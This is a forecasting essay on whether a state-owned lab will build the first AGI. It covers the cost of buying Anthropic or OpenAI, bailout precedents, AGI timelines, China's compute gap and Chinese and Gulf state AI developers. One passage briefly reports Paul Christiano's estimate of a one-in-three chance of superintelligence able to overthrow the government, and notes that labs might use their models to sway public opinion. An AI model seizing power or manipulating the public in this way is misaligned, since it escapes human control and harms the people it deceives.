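| 5% | $65 billion | $88 billion | $63 billion |
| 50% | $650 billion | $875 billion | $625 billion |
| 51% | $663 billion | $893 billion | $638 billion |

The federal government spends about $200 billion a year on research and development, according to Schneier and Sanders. At the lower valuation, 5% of Anthropic would cost about a third of that annual budget, and 51% would cost more than three times as much as the budget. The government would probably have to pay extra for a majority, because buyers usually pay well above the market price for control. A 30% premium would raise the price of 51% from $663 billion to about $862 billion.

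A president might find $65 billion for a small stake by combining money from several programs, or could accept a stake as a gift. But no existing program has the $663 billion needed to buy a majority at today's prices, so that purchase would need as large a vote in Congress as a compulsory takeover would. *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro 2026) argues that the government might be able to take control by force for much less than the market price, but owners who are free to refuse have no reason to accept a discount.

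### How much the government would need to own

A 5% government stake would not count as nationalization under either reading of the forecasting question, although Techdirt described the talk of one as nationalizing the industry. A 5% shareholder can't choose the board, stop a training run or demand a copy of a model. If the terms resembled those of its Intel stake, the government also couldn't vote its shares freely.

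Sanders's 50% would also fall just short of a majority. The bill covers AI companies with revenue of at least $200 million a year, according to 杨's Chinese news article *美参议员桑德斯：对美国大型AI公司一次性征收50%股权税*. Even without a majority, the government would receive voting shares, as many board seats as the other owners, and the power to block decisions that harm the public. Officials could presumably use that power to stop a training run, which would meet half of the broad reading. Unless the terms also gave them the finished model, the lab would count as private under both readings.

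Buying 51% of Anthropic's ordinary shares would not give the government control, because the founders have a special voting share and a trust elects most of the board. Even if the government bought every ordinary share, it would have only 49.9% of the general vote. Owning the company's profits and assets would meet the narrow reading, but the government couldn't tell the managers what to do, so no sensible government would spend $663 billion on those terms.

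The government could also gain control without ownership. According to Anthropic's prospectus, the founders' share and the trust's stock carry no claim on profits. The founders and trustees could therefore, in principle, hand control to the government for almost nothing, if they were willing and the company's charter allowed it. Ordinary shareholders would still own the company, so this would fail the narrow reading, but it could meet the broad one if the government gained power over training and got the model. A golden share like the one in U.S. Steel could do the same if its terms covered training runs and model weights instead of jobs and factories.

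OpenAI would be simpler to buy. The OpenAI Foundation and Microsoft together hold about 53% of the company, and the foundation appoints the board, so the government could get a majority stake and control of the board by making deals with two organizations. Microsoft would want hundreds of billions of dollars. The foundation would have to explain how giving up OpenAI served its charitable mission, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise it, could object.

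### What a stock market listing changes

Anthropic's listing has made the company richer and therefore more expensive to take over. It raised $107.3 billion from the public offering and a private sale of shares (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). Mowshowitz found that it already had $131 billion on hand and that its cash flow was positive in the first half of the year. With up to $238 billion on hand, Anthropic doesn't need government money and has little reason to accept the conditions attached to it.

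The listing also gives Anthropic a public price. Before November, the government and the owners could have argued for years about what the company was worth. Now any offer below the market price would look like a bad deal, and news of an offer would push the price up. Even without an offer, the price can move a lot. Anthropic was worth $2.01 trillion shortly before noon on its first day of trading and about $260 billion less by the close.

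Ordinary savers will gradually become shareholders too, directly and through pension funds. A politician who wanted to take the company for less than it was worth would then be taking money from voters' retirement accounts. This matters less for now, because the 980 million shares in the public offering were about 5% of the company by the Associated Press's figures. Founders, staff, and earlier investors hold most of the rest, so it will matter more as they sell.

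In a crash, the same savers would instead want the government to save the company, because they would be losing money.

### The argument for a rescue

Schneier and Nathan Sanders (not the senator) published their case for a rescue in August 2026. They argue that frontier models are useful but a bad business, because a model costs a great deal to train and loses most of its value within months, when a better one appears. The leading models are so alike that companies must compete on price, and Chinese and open developers give away models that are only a few months behind. Corporate customers are also learning to use AI more sparingly.

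If investors concluded that the labs would never earn enough, OpenAI and Anthropic could collapse while hundreds of millions of people still used their products. Schneier and Sanders want the government to step in then and split each company in two. The research side would become something like a national laboratory, overseen by Congress. The data centers would become regulated public utilities with local or regional owners. Executives and investors would get no generous payoff, and researchers would earn civil service salaries.

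When the article came out, Nvidia's shares were slumping and SpaceX's had fallen sharply since its June listing. By November, SpaceX had recovered to about $1.95 trillion, 7% below its value at the end of its first trading day, and Anthropic had completed the largest public offering ever. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter, which he considers disappointing by its standards. Fast growth doesn't rule out later failure, but neither SpaceX nor Anthropic looks close to needing a rescue.

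A crash would make a majority stake affordable. In October, the research firm New Constructs estimated that Anthropic might be worth as little as $144 billion. At that price, 51% would cost $73 billion, roughly what 5% costs now. The buyer would also have to deal with the company's leases. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus includes $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure. A bankruptcy court could let the company cancel many of these, but it needs data centers to train frontier models, so the government would have to keep paying for a good part of them.

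### Past rescues

The United States has more readily become the majority owner of large companies by rescuing them than by seizing them in peacetime. During the Depression, a federal agency held shares in about half of the country's banks. Harrell notes that since the 1950s the government has usually owned stakes in private companies only as part of temporary bailouts.

| Company | Trigger | What the government took | How long it kept it |
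|---|---|---|---|
| Conrail | The bankruptcy of Penn Central in 1970, and of other northeastern railroads | A new company that Congress set up to run the lines, in which the government came to hold 85% of the shares | 1976 to 1987 |
| General Motors | The company ran out of cash in the 2008 financial crisis | 61% of the shares after bankruptcy | A majority from July 2009 to November 2010, and the last shares until December 2013 |
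| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | Mortgage losses in 2008 | The powers of directors and shareholders, and rights to buy 79.9% of the ordinary shares | From September 2008, and still in place in August 2025 |

In each case, the government thought the economy couldn't do without what the company provided, and no private buyer was ready to take the company on. OpenAI and Anthropic might meet the first condition by the time they failed, especially if the military depended on them. But a private buyer would probably come forward. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Nvidia could afford a bankrupt lab, and some already own part of a lab and rent chips to it. Bank regulators usually sell a failed bank to a healthy one instead of keeping it, and officials would probably try the same with a lab. They might have to keep it if competition law ruled out a sale to Google or Microsoft, or if the crash had hurt those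 companies too.

The degree of control varied. The Obama administration forced out General Motors' chief executive before the bankruptcy and helped choose the new board, but left the managers to run the business. At Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the regulator took full legal control, while the Treasury for years did not exercise its rights to the ordinary shares. A strict reader could therefore say the government never owned most of either company, although few people would call them private. If officials rescued a lab this way, forecasters could argue for a long time about whether it was nationalized.

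All three rescues lasted long enough to cover the last stage of AGI development, but the time needed to arrange them varied widely. Conrail began running trains almost six years after Penn Central failed. General Motors went from its first emergency loan to state ownership in about seven months. The rescue of the mortgage companies took weeks, because Congress had passed a law that July giving the government the necessary powers. No such law exists for AI labs, and a lab's best researchers could find other jobs in a week.

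### Whether a rescued lab would build AGI first

Investors would be most likely to abandon the labs if AI progress slowed, and in that case AGI would probably be many years away. If the government rescued a lab, it might sell the lab before anyone built AGI, as it sold its shares in General Motors.

The crash that Schneier and Sanders describe is more relevant. In it, the technology keeps working and only the profits disappear, so AGI could still be close. But Google and Meta earn their money from advertising, so they could keep training models after OpenAI and Anthropic ran out of cash. They could also hire the failed labs' staff, particularly if the government offered them only civil service salaries.

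Schneier and Sanders don't want the rescued labs to build AGI. They call it a "fanciful and anti-social goal" and would limit spending on training according to its public benefit. A government that followed their plan would own two former frontier labs and take them out of the race to AGI. A government that was more worried about China might keep AGI as the labs' goal and pay whatever it took to keep their researchers. Only this second kind of rescue would make a nationalized organization much more likely to build the first AGI.

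Suppose there is a 10% chance that OpenAI or Anthropic fails financially before anyone builds AGI, a 30% chance that the government, rather than a private buyer, then ends up with most of the lab, and a 15% chance that the rescued lab then builds the first AGI while the government still owns it. The chance of all three happening is just under 0.5%. The inputs are guesses, but doubling any one of them would still leave the result below 1%. The earlier estimate of 7% for the narrow reading already allowed for owners who agree to sell, so the possibility of a rescue gives little reason to raise it.

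## Whether a state-run lab could be ready in time and stay ahead

A government that seizes, buys or rescues a lab still has to build AGI before anyone else does. Its chances depend on how soon AGI arrives, how quickly officials can act, and how much of its lead the lab keeps after changing owners.

### When AGI might arrive

Over the past year, forecasters on Metaculus have moved their date for AGI closer and their date for a state project to build it further away:

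| Event | Median in October 2025 | Median in the second half of 2026 | Middle 50% of the later forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| First weakly general AI system | August 2027 | September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 |
| First AGI by Matthew Barnett's tests | October 2033 | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |
| Launch of a Manhattan- or Apollo-style project toward AGI | November 2027 | February 2028 | July 2026 to July 2033 |

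In October 2025, the median forecast on Anthony's question for the start of such a project was almost six years earlier than Metaculus' median for AGI by Barnett's tests. The gap has since shrunk to two years and nine months. A project that began on its median date would start five months after the first weakly general system.

Some of these forecasts look stale. The later one gives a 25% chance of a launch before July 10, 2026, but no project on that scale has begun. Some forecasters may be counting smaller programs or may not have updated their forecasts. In mid-2025, the forecast on Anthony's question gave a 12% chance to dates after 2049, which presumably includes never.

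METR, a research group that tests AI models, tracks the length of task a model can finish half the time, where length means how long a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now manage up to 27 hours. At that pace, models would handle a month of full-time work by September 2027 and a year of it by the autumn of 2028. Most of the tasks involve software and have checkable answers, so the trend is weaker evidence about other kinds of work.

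The most aggressive recent forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), relies on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the update, METR estimated that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the speedup. The group, which includes Daniel Kokotajlo of *AI 2027*, now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They define this as AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

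Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR considers much of it open to several interpretations. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) also objects that the assessment covers only AI research. Mastering other fields may take data that faster AI research can't supply.

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) interviewed Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher whose median date for full automation is 2040. Erdil sees about a 20% chance that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, will produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence that AI could keep speeding up its own development with a fixed supply of chips and data.

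The recent record of AI forecasts is a reason to take the earlier dates seriously. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that nearly everyone had expected slower progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated it most.

### What the government would have to do first

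A state project needs a decision, legal authority, money, secure sites and staff. Officials can decide quickly, as the Commerce Department did when it restricted Fable 5 three days after its release. Congress has to provide the authority and money, and it can also act quickly when frightened, as it did when Covid-19 struck in early 2020.

Secure sites take much longer to build. *America's Superintelligence Project* warns that China could use foreign-made parts to spy on or sabotage a national project's data centers, and that moving the supply chains to the United States would take years. Most chip fabrication and packaging happens in Taiwan. The government could start with parts it doesn't fully trust and accept some painful trade-offs, or wait and probably lose the race.

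The project would also need staff willing to work at a guarded site. A prediction market called *"Manhattan Project" for AGI before 2029?* counts a project only if at least 200 core researchers move to a secure location. Background checks normally take months, and many researchers at the leading labs are foreigners.

A more orderly plan would be slower still. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. It would begin with an agreement and a pilot project, scale up gradually, and absorb the remaining private projects only in its fourth phase. Belfield expects institutions like this to take years or decades to build. That might be fast enough if AGI arrives around 2040, Erdil's median estimate, but it is far too slow if AGI arrives in 2028.

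Safety checks would also take time. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a board of technical experts with legal power to approve or reject each new model, and formal checkpoints where staff must show that it is safe to continue. A private rival without such checks could move faster, unless the government stopped it.

Short timelines therefore favor companies, which already have the staff, the chips and a nearly finished product. A common counterargument is that a shock could make the government move faster. The Cairo Review predicts that the timing of any full takeover will depend on how officials perceive the risk and on leaps in AI. Rapid progress makes such leaps more likely, so the government might act faster if timelines are short.

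But a shock mainly speeds up decisions, laws and spending. Congress can't create an experienced research team by passing a law. A frightened government with only a year left would have to take over a working lab. Under the narrow reading, it could still do this very late.

### A state lab built from scratch

The Energy Department's Genesis Mission is the nearest thing the United States has to a state AI lab. President Trump launched it in November 2025 with an executive order that compares its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. The mission connects the department's 17 national laboratories, their supercomputers and the government's scientific data, so that researchers can train scientific models and use AI agents to test ideas. It aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade, but its stated goals do not include building AGI.

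In December 2025, the department announced agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI. To reach AGI first, a government lab would have to beat several of the mission's partners.

It would also need far more computing power. The department's biggest planned machine is Solstice, which Nvidia and Oracle agreed to build at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. It would have 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, equivalent to about 250,000 H100s, and many scientists would have to share it. OpenAI planned about 400,000 Blackwell chips for a single campus in Abilene, Texas, and was already using 1.7 million H100-equivalents across all its sites at the end of 2025. If OpenAI has kept quadrupling its computing power each year, Solstice would have less than 4% of OpenAI's total today.

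The government could turn the Genesis Mission into an AGI project by taking chips from companies and hiring away their researchers. That would bring most of the difficulties of a takeover without providing a working lab. Building from scratch makes sense only if AGI is a decade or more away, and companies would keep improving in the meantime.

### What a seized lab might lose

A takeover would give the government a leading lab immediately, but the lab might not stay in the lead. jhallard argues this in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, drawing on a few years of technical work at a frontier lab. A steel mill can keep making steel under a new owner because engineers know the process, but a frontier lab has no settled process. Researchers choose some training settings by intuition, and experiments sometimes succeed for reasons nobody can explain. Much of what the staff know is not written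 down, so the government can't seize it.

The people who know it can also leave. California doesn't enforce non-compete agreements, so they can go to a rival. Many of the most important researchers are already worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and some chose their employer for its mission. The government might do no better than Meta, which, according to jhallard, still hadn't rejoined the leading American labs by early 2026 despite its costly hiring of rivals' researchers.

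When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to resign and follow him to Microsoft, and he returned as CEO within days. Employees of a nationalized lab could make the same threat if another company was ready to hire them.

jhallard imagines how a lab might decline if the Pentagon forced Anthropic to remove Claude's refusals. The staff obey, but the job takes twice as long as usual. Three or four senior researchers leave within a month, and their teams need reorganizing. Investors begin to worry about political risk, so the company struggles to pay for computing it has already ordered. The government guarantees those payments in return for board seats. Secrecy rules then divide the staff, and development slows to "the speed of Lockheed Martin". The government ends up controlling a company that has fallen behind.

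Anthropic's real dispute with the government has gone differently so far. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, and a Commerce Department directive kept its best models from the public for more than two weeks, but investors still valued the company at over $1 trillion in November. So political pressure alone doesn't seem to start the decline. But nobody forced Anthropic to retrain Claude, and employees who admire their company for standing up to the government might leave once they work for the government.

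### Ways to keep the staff and the lead

The government could pay people to stay. A takeover law could honor employees' unvested shares and pay them out over several years. A private operator could run the lab, as one runs Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, so that civil service pay limits wouldn't apply. Paying 200 key researchers $50 million a year each would cost $10 billion a year, a fifth of OpenAI's computing bill for 2026. But a contract can't make people work as hard as they did before, and extra pay matters least to researchers who are already rich.

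Staff would have less reason to leave if no other lab could train a frontier model. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the government might use the Defense Production Act to claim so much computing power that nobody else could train one. This could have much the same effect as nationalization without a change of owner. It is doubtful whether the government could do this in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

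A company could hardly escape nationalization by moving abroad. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that a move would involve hundreds or thousands of staff and millions of chips, whereas smugglers often move a few thousand chips at a time. The government would almost certainly notice. Individual researchers could still leave, particularly those with foreign citizenship. Officials could use their visas to pressure them, but jhallard thinks this might do more damage than seizing equipment.

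Pooling several labs' chips could make up for some of the disruption. Berg and Ho estimated that pooling would increase computing power fourfold or fivefold. OpenAI gains about that much in a year of normal growth, so pooling might offset roughly a year's delay. According to jhallard, a lab could start using another lab's data centers within weeks if it had the skill to run them, whereas new chips take months or years to arrive. Research methods are harder to pool, because a technique that suits one lab's models may not suit another's.

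Automation may weaken the staff's position more than any of these measures. A lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers is hard to coerce. If AI does most of the research and 15 executives supervise it, the government can treat the lab much like a defense contractor. jhallard therefore thinks the government may get what it wants by waiting.

If Lifland and colleagues are right, a company could have a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, which by their definition would be worth more to the company than its human researchers. The human researchers' threat to resign would then lose much of its force, but AGI might be only months away. Officials would have a brief period to take over a lab without ruining it, and they would have to recognize that period in time.

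### If a takeover slows the leader

The leading American labs are so close that one could lose first place after a short delay. jhallard describes the lead changing hands within weeks or even days. If the government took over the leading lab and set it back by two months, a private rival would probably finish first. The answer to the forecasting question would then be no, even though the government owned a frontier lab.

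The government might also pick the wrong lab. In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave OpenAI a 23% chance of building AGI first and Anthropic 18%. By those forecasts, taking over OpenAI then, without harming its work, would have given the government less than a one in four chance of owning the first lab to build AGI. Taking over both companies would have raised that chance to about 41%. Officials could choose better by waiting until one lab was clearly about to succeed, but such a lead might be visible for only a few weeks.

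If the government took over every leading American lab, it would remove the domestic competition, but it would also have to take over the AI divisions of Google and Meta, which are much harder to separate from their parent companies. It would be cheaper to own one lab and forbid the others from training more advanced models, but that would require the licensing law that Trump has ruled out.

Foreign labs would keep competing while the United States took over its AI industry. jhallard put the American lead over China at about seven months in early 2026. The United States could stay ahead if taking over the whole industry caused a few months of disruption, but a year's delay might let a Chinese lab finish first. It could reduce this risk by getting China to agree to slow down too, though such an agreement would also make a state project less urgent.

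These obstacles affect the estimate less than the disagreement over dates might suggest. Suppose the government's chance of owning the lab that builds the first American AGI is 4% if AGI arrives before 2029, when only an emergency takeover would be quick enough, and 9% if it arrives later, under another president and with more time to prepare. If the chance of AGI before 2029 is 20%, Erdil's figure for an early intelligence explosion and a rough stand-in for early AGI, the overall chance is 8%. If it is 50%, close to Kokotajlo's view, the overall chance is 6.5%. The earlier estimate of 7% lies between the two.

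### Whether companies could become too powerful

All of this assumes that the government will still be able to take over a lab when it wants to. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, doubts that it can count on this for long. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he sees a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows development. Christiano is concerned about AI systems that act on their own, but a company that controlled such a system could presumably also resist a takeover. By then, however, someone would already have built the first AGI.

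Companies could gain more ordinary kinds of power before then. Peter Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, expects them to lobby against limits on AI and perhaps to use their own models to persuade the public. As businesses, armies and households come to depend on AI, interfering with the companies that supply it will also do more damage. Barnett thinks governments could reverse the companies' political influence but would find society's dependence on AI harder to undo.

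Technical progress could also make labs harder to supervise. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A dangerous model might eventually need so few chips that officials couldn't find the people training it. For now, the leading labs are easy to find, and Anthropic switched off its best models when it got a letter from the commerce secretary.

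Barnett recommends that governments act early by tracking AI chips, requiring companies to report their models' new abilities, and perhaps placing permanent inspectors in the labs, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power plants. The aim is to enable governments to stop AI development, which doesn't require owning the labs, but the information they gathered would also make nationalization easier.

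## China and other countries with state-owned developers

The 7% estimate for state ownership assumes that an American lab builds AGI first. If a foreign lab does, the answer depends on who owns that lab, and some foreign governments already own AI developers. China is the United States' only serious rival. Together, the two countries control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier models, according to Woodward and Rogoyski.

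### How far behind China is

In early December 2026, the best Chinese open model was about three months behind the best publicly available American models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap by finding when a closed model first reached each open model's score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI, scored 337 on December 3. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the newer Fable 5.2 scored 368.

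The lag depends on when it is measured. It was 64 days when Moonshot published the model's weights on November 4, and it grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model comes out. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases, so the lag would reach about eight months before its next one if no other Chinese lab released a better model first.

The hardware gap looks much worse for China. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the country's largest for AI, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates Horinger's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. The estimate is based on the site's power capacity, inferred from cooling equipment visible in satellite images,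 and on which Huawei chips would fill the buildings. OpenAI was using more than 20 times as much computing capacity at the end of 2025, though across many sites.

Part of the explanation is that Horinger is a single site. Chinese companies have many others and also rent American chips in foreign data centers. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) projects that, if controls stay fairly loose, the United States will have six or seven times as much computing power in 2027 as Chinese firms can use. That gap is half the size of the one between Horinger and Colossus 2.

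Following also costs less than leading, because a developer can train its model on answers from a better one, a technique called distillation, and skip many of the experiments the leader paid for. Distillation works well for catching up but is much less useful for overtaking, since it requires a better model to learn from.

The three-month figure may also understate how far behind Chinese models are. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Kimi K3, Moonshot's previous flagship, was 95 days behind at launch by Raschka's method, but did badly on hacking tests by British and American government testers. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it reached step 17 on average,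 while the leading American models reached step 28.5. The American labs may also have reached any given score earlier with unreleased models.

The hardware gap probably matters more than the benchmark lag in determining who builds AGI first. The benchmark lag shows how soon a Chinese lab can match products already on sale. But the first AGI may depend on methods that nobody has published, and a lab with more chips can test more ideas and run more AI researchers at once.

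American restrictions now threaten both ways Chinese labs have kept up. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19 requires licenses meant to restrict Chinese companies' use of large numbers of advanced American chips in foreign data centers. OpenAI and Anthropic have also become better at blocking distillation. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that these safeguards have helped delay the next flagship model from Z.ai, another leading lab, and that the new rule could push it into 2027. Moonshot expects a year or more between major releases if it loses its foreign computing entirely. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models could lag by up to nine months.

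Huawei can't make up the difference soon. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will produce roughly a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. Huawei is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, but by then Nvidia will get nine times as much computing power as Huawei from each gigabyte, up from nearly three times. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

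China has plenty of electricity, and *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) argues that its construction of power plants could help narrow the gap. But cheap power is of limited use without chips. Rhodium Group's scenarios for 2030 range from a threefold to a 17-fold American lead. The lead is smallest if Washington lets Chinese firms rent from American cloud companies and China's chip production goes well, and largest if Washington enforces strict controls and that production goes badly.

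China's chances of building AGI first improve if AGI takes longer to arrive. A rough guess is that a Chinese lab has a 4% chance of coming first if AGI arrives before 2029 and a 10% chance if it arrives later, or 7% overall if the two periods are equally likely. A long American pause that China didn't join would raise these figures a lot. Countries other than the United States and China together have perhaps a 1% chance.

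### Who owns the Chinese labs

Most leading Chinese labs are private. DeepSeek, the best known abroad, belongs mainly to its founder, Liang Wenfeng. In *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*, Jiang (2026) reports that Liang led the company's first outside funding round himself, which kept him in control, and repeatedly told investors that he was still pursuing AGI.

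Most of the state money in DeepSeek came with its second funding round, in October 2026. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reported that the investors included some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions. According to 智东西's summary of that report, *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), state investors supplied 27% of the 105.5 billion yuan, compared with 2% of the first round. They included the telephone companies China Mobile and China Telecom, the insurer China Life and a national AI fund.

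State investors bought about 27% of DeepSeek's second funding round, which is a much smaller share of the company. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* found in company registration records that the round's investors together hold 17.3% of DeepSeek. The state investors' share of that is about 4.7% of the company. Adding their small part of the first round gives roughly 5%, the same proportion that OpenAI offered Washington. DeepSeek would still count as private under the narrow reading.

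DeepSeek doubled its fundraising target while it was still raising money, partly because Nvidia's best chips kept getting more expensive. If American controls make computing power scarcer, Chinese labs will need more capital, and the state has a great deal of it.

Other leading developers also have private or mixed ownership. Moonshot is a startup with Alibaba and Tencent among its backers. Alibaba's shares trade in New York and Hong Kong, and Z.ai and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Z.ai grew out of Tsinghua University, a public institution, and several city governments' funds have invested in it.

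A few Chinese developers are already state-owned. China Telecom, which the central government controls, trains its own large models and announced in 2024 that it had trained one with a trillion parameters entirely on Chinese chips. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute backed by the city government, publishes the Intern series of open models. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence is a similar institute backed by the Beijing city government and the science ministry. If any of these built AGI first, the answer to the question would be yes, even if the government had not taken over a private company. But their models have generally trailed those of Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, so they account for perhaps a tenth of the chance that China builds AGI first.

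### How Beijing steers private labs

Officials have many ways to influence the private labs. Since August 2023, companies have had to register generative AI services with the internet regulator and pass a security assessment before offering them to the Chinese public. These requirements give officials power over release but not training.

The state is also a major customer and supplier. According to the Cairo Review, the agency that supervises the central government's companies pushes them to build computing centers and work with AI firms. China's latest five-year plan covers government purchases of computing services, and national monitoring and dispatch of computing capacity. A lab that follows official priorities may get contracts and chips. The American rule on foreign data centers should increase the state's influence, because a lab that can't rent computing in Malaysia has to find it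 in China.

Special shares give the Chinese state a board seat at some companies. In 2021, a state-backed investor bought 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and gained the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. The other two can outvote that director, so by the OECD's test the state has influence rather than control. But the company is unlikely to ignore a director who represents the internet regulator.

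The Chinese government can also make it hard for people and companies to leave. In 2025, the press reported that officials were advising AI founders and researchers to avoid traveling to the United States. When Meta agreed that December to buy Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore, China's commerce ministry opened a review within days. Moving abroad is therefore a risky way for a Chinese founder to escape supervision.

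Together, these tools bring private Chinese labs closer than American ones to meeting the broad reading. When a lab publishes its weights, the government can download and use the model like anyone else, though a lab with AGI might well stop publishing. Officials could presumably also stop a training run with a phone call, but the IAPS definition requires formal authority, which registration rules don't provide. A reasonable guess is that about half of the scenarios in which a Chinese developer builds AGI first would count as government-led.

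### Whether Beijing would take a lab over

The Cairo Review argues that Beijing has less reason than Washington to seize a lab because it has many other tools. It calls the Chinese approach "state steering" and describes the state as building a "strategic exoskeleton" around the industry instead of absorbing it. Official policy also commits the party to supporting private business, as does a 2025 law on the private economy.

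A takeover could also drive away the people who make the labs good. The best Chinese labs depend on young engineers, open research and commercial customers. A nationalized lab whose managers spent their time answering to ministries might fall behind even with priority access to state computing. The Cairo Review finds signs that officials recognize this risk, since policy documents emphasize attracting talent, reforming pay and letting people move between companies and institutes.

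Beijing's treatment of the financial company Ant Group supports this view, because officials ended the company's independence but left it in private hands. Regulators stopped Ant's share offering in November 2020 after its founder, Jack Ma, criticized them, and then made the company restructure. Ma gave up control in early 2023, but the state did not become the majority owner.

The analysis lists five conditions under which Beijing might go further:

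- A lab becomes indispensable but resists official guidance.
- A model causes a major safety or political incident.
- War or an acute crisis breaks out, for instance over Taiwan.
- An American or allied lab crosses a dangerous threshold while China still depends on private firms with other priorities.
- Leading labs escape the state's control by relying on foreign computing or capital.

If AGI seemed close, the first and fourth could occur together. The Chinese Communist Party, which tolerates no rival centers of power, would have to decide whether Liang Wenfeng or any other founder should own the most powerful technology in the world. Chinese leaders would also face fewer obstacles than an American president, since no Chinese court is likely to block a seizure as the Supreme Court did when Truman seized the steel mills in 1952.

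Buying the lab would also be cheap. DeepSeek's second round valued it at $91.7 billion, so 51% would cost about $47 billion, compared with $663 billion for the same share of Anthropic at its lower valuation. State investors already know the company, and a few could buy more of it.

The objection that nationalization would drive away talent is weaker in China than in the United States. An engineer who didn't want to work for a nationalized OpenAI could join another lab in San Francisco. In China, the other labs might be under similar government orders, and engineers might not be allowed to leave the country. The government could keep engineers in their jobs this way, but it couldn't force them to have good ideas.

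Scarce chips provide another motive, because a country with far less computing power than its rival gains more from concentrating it in one project. By the estimates that Cottier and Bye used, Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026, equivalent to roughly 690,000 H100s. Together, they would have given a single project about 40% of the computing power OpenAI was using three months earlier. But Beijing could direct chips to one private lab without buying it.

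Even under the five conditions, The Cairo Review expects tighter licensing, mandatory government access and partnerships with state companies to come first. This is persuasive for the early stages of a crisis, but less so for the last months before AGI, when leaders might not trust anyone they don't employ. The chance that the state has taken majority ownership of a private lab by the time that lab wins seems to be about 15%. Adding the tenth of cases in which a state-owned developer wins gives a one in four chance that a Chinese AGI would count as nationalized under the narrow reading.

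### The Gulf and Europe

Abu Dhabi and Saudi Arabia have the clearest examples of state-owned AI developers outside China:

| Developer | Owner | What it has built | State-owned under the narrow reading? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology Innovation Institute, Abu Dhabi | The Abu Dhabi government | The Falcon series of open models | Yes |
| Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, Abu Dhabi | Public university | K2 models, and Jais, an Arabic model, with partners | Yes |
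| G42, Abu Dhabi | Investors including a state fund and Microsoft, with a member of the ruling family as chairman | Arabic models and data centers | Unclear |
| Humain, Saudi Arabia | Mainly the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund | ALLaM, a series of Arabic models, and data centers | Yes |
| OpenEuroLLM, European Union | A publicly funded consortium of universities, companies and computing centers | Open models for European languages | Only in part |

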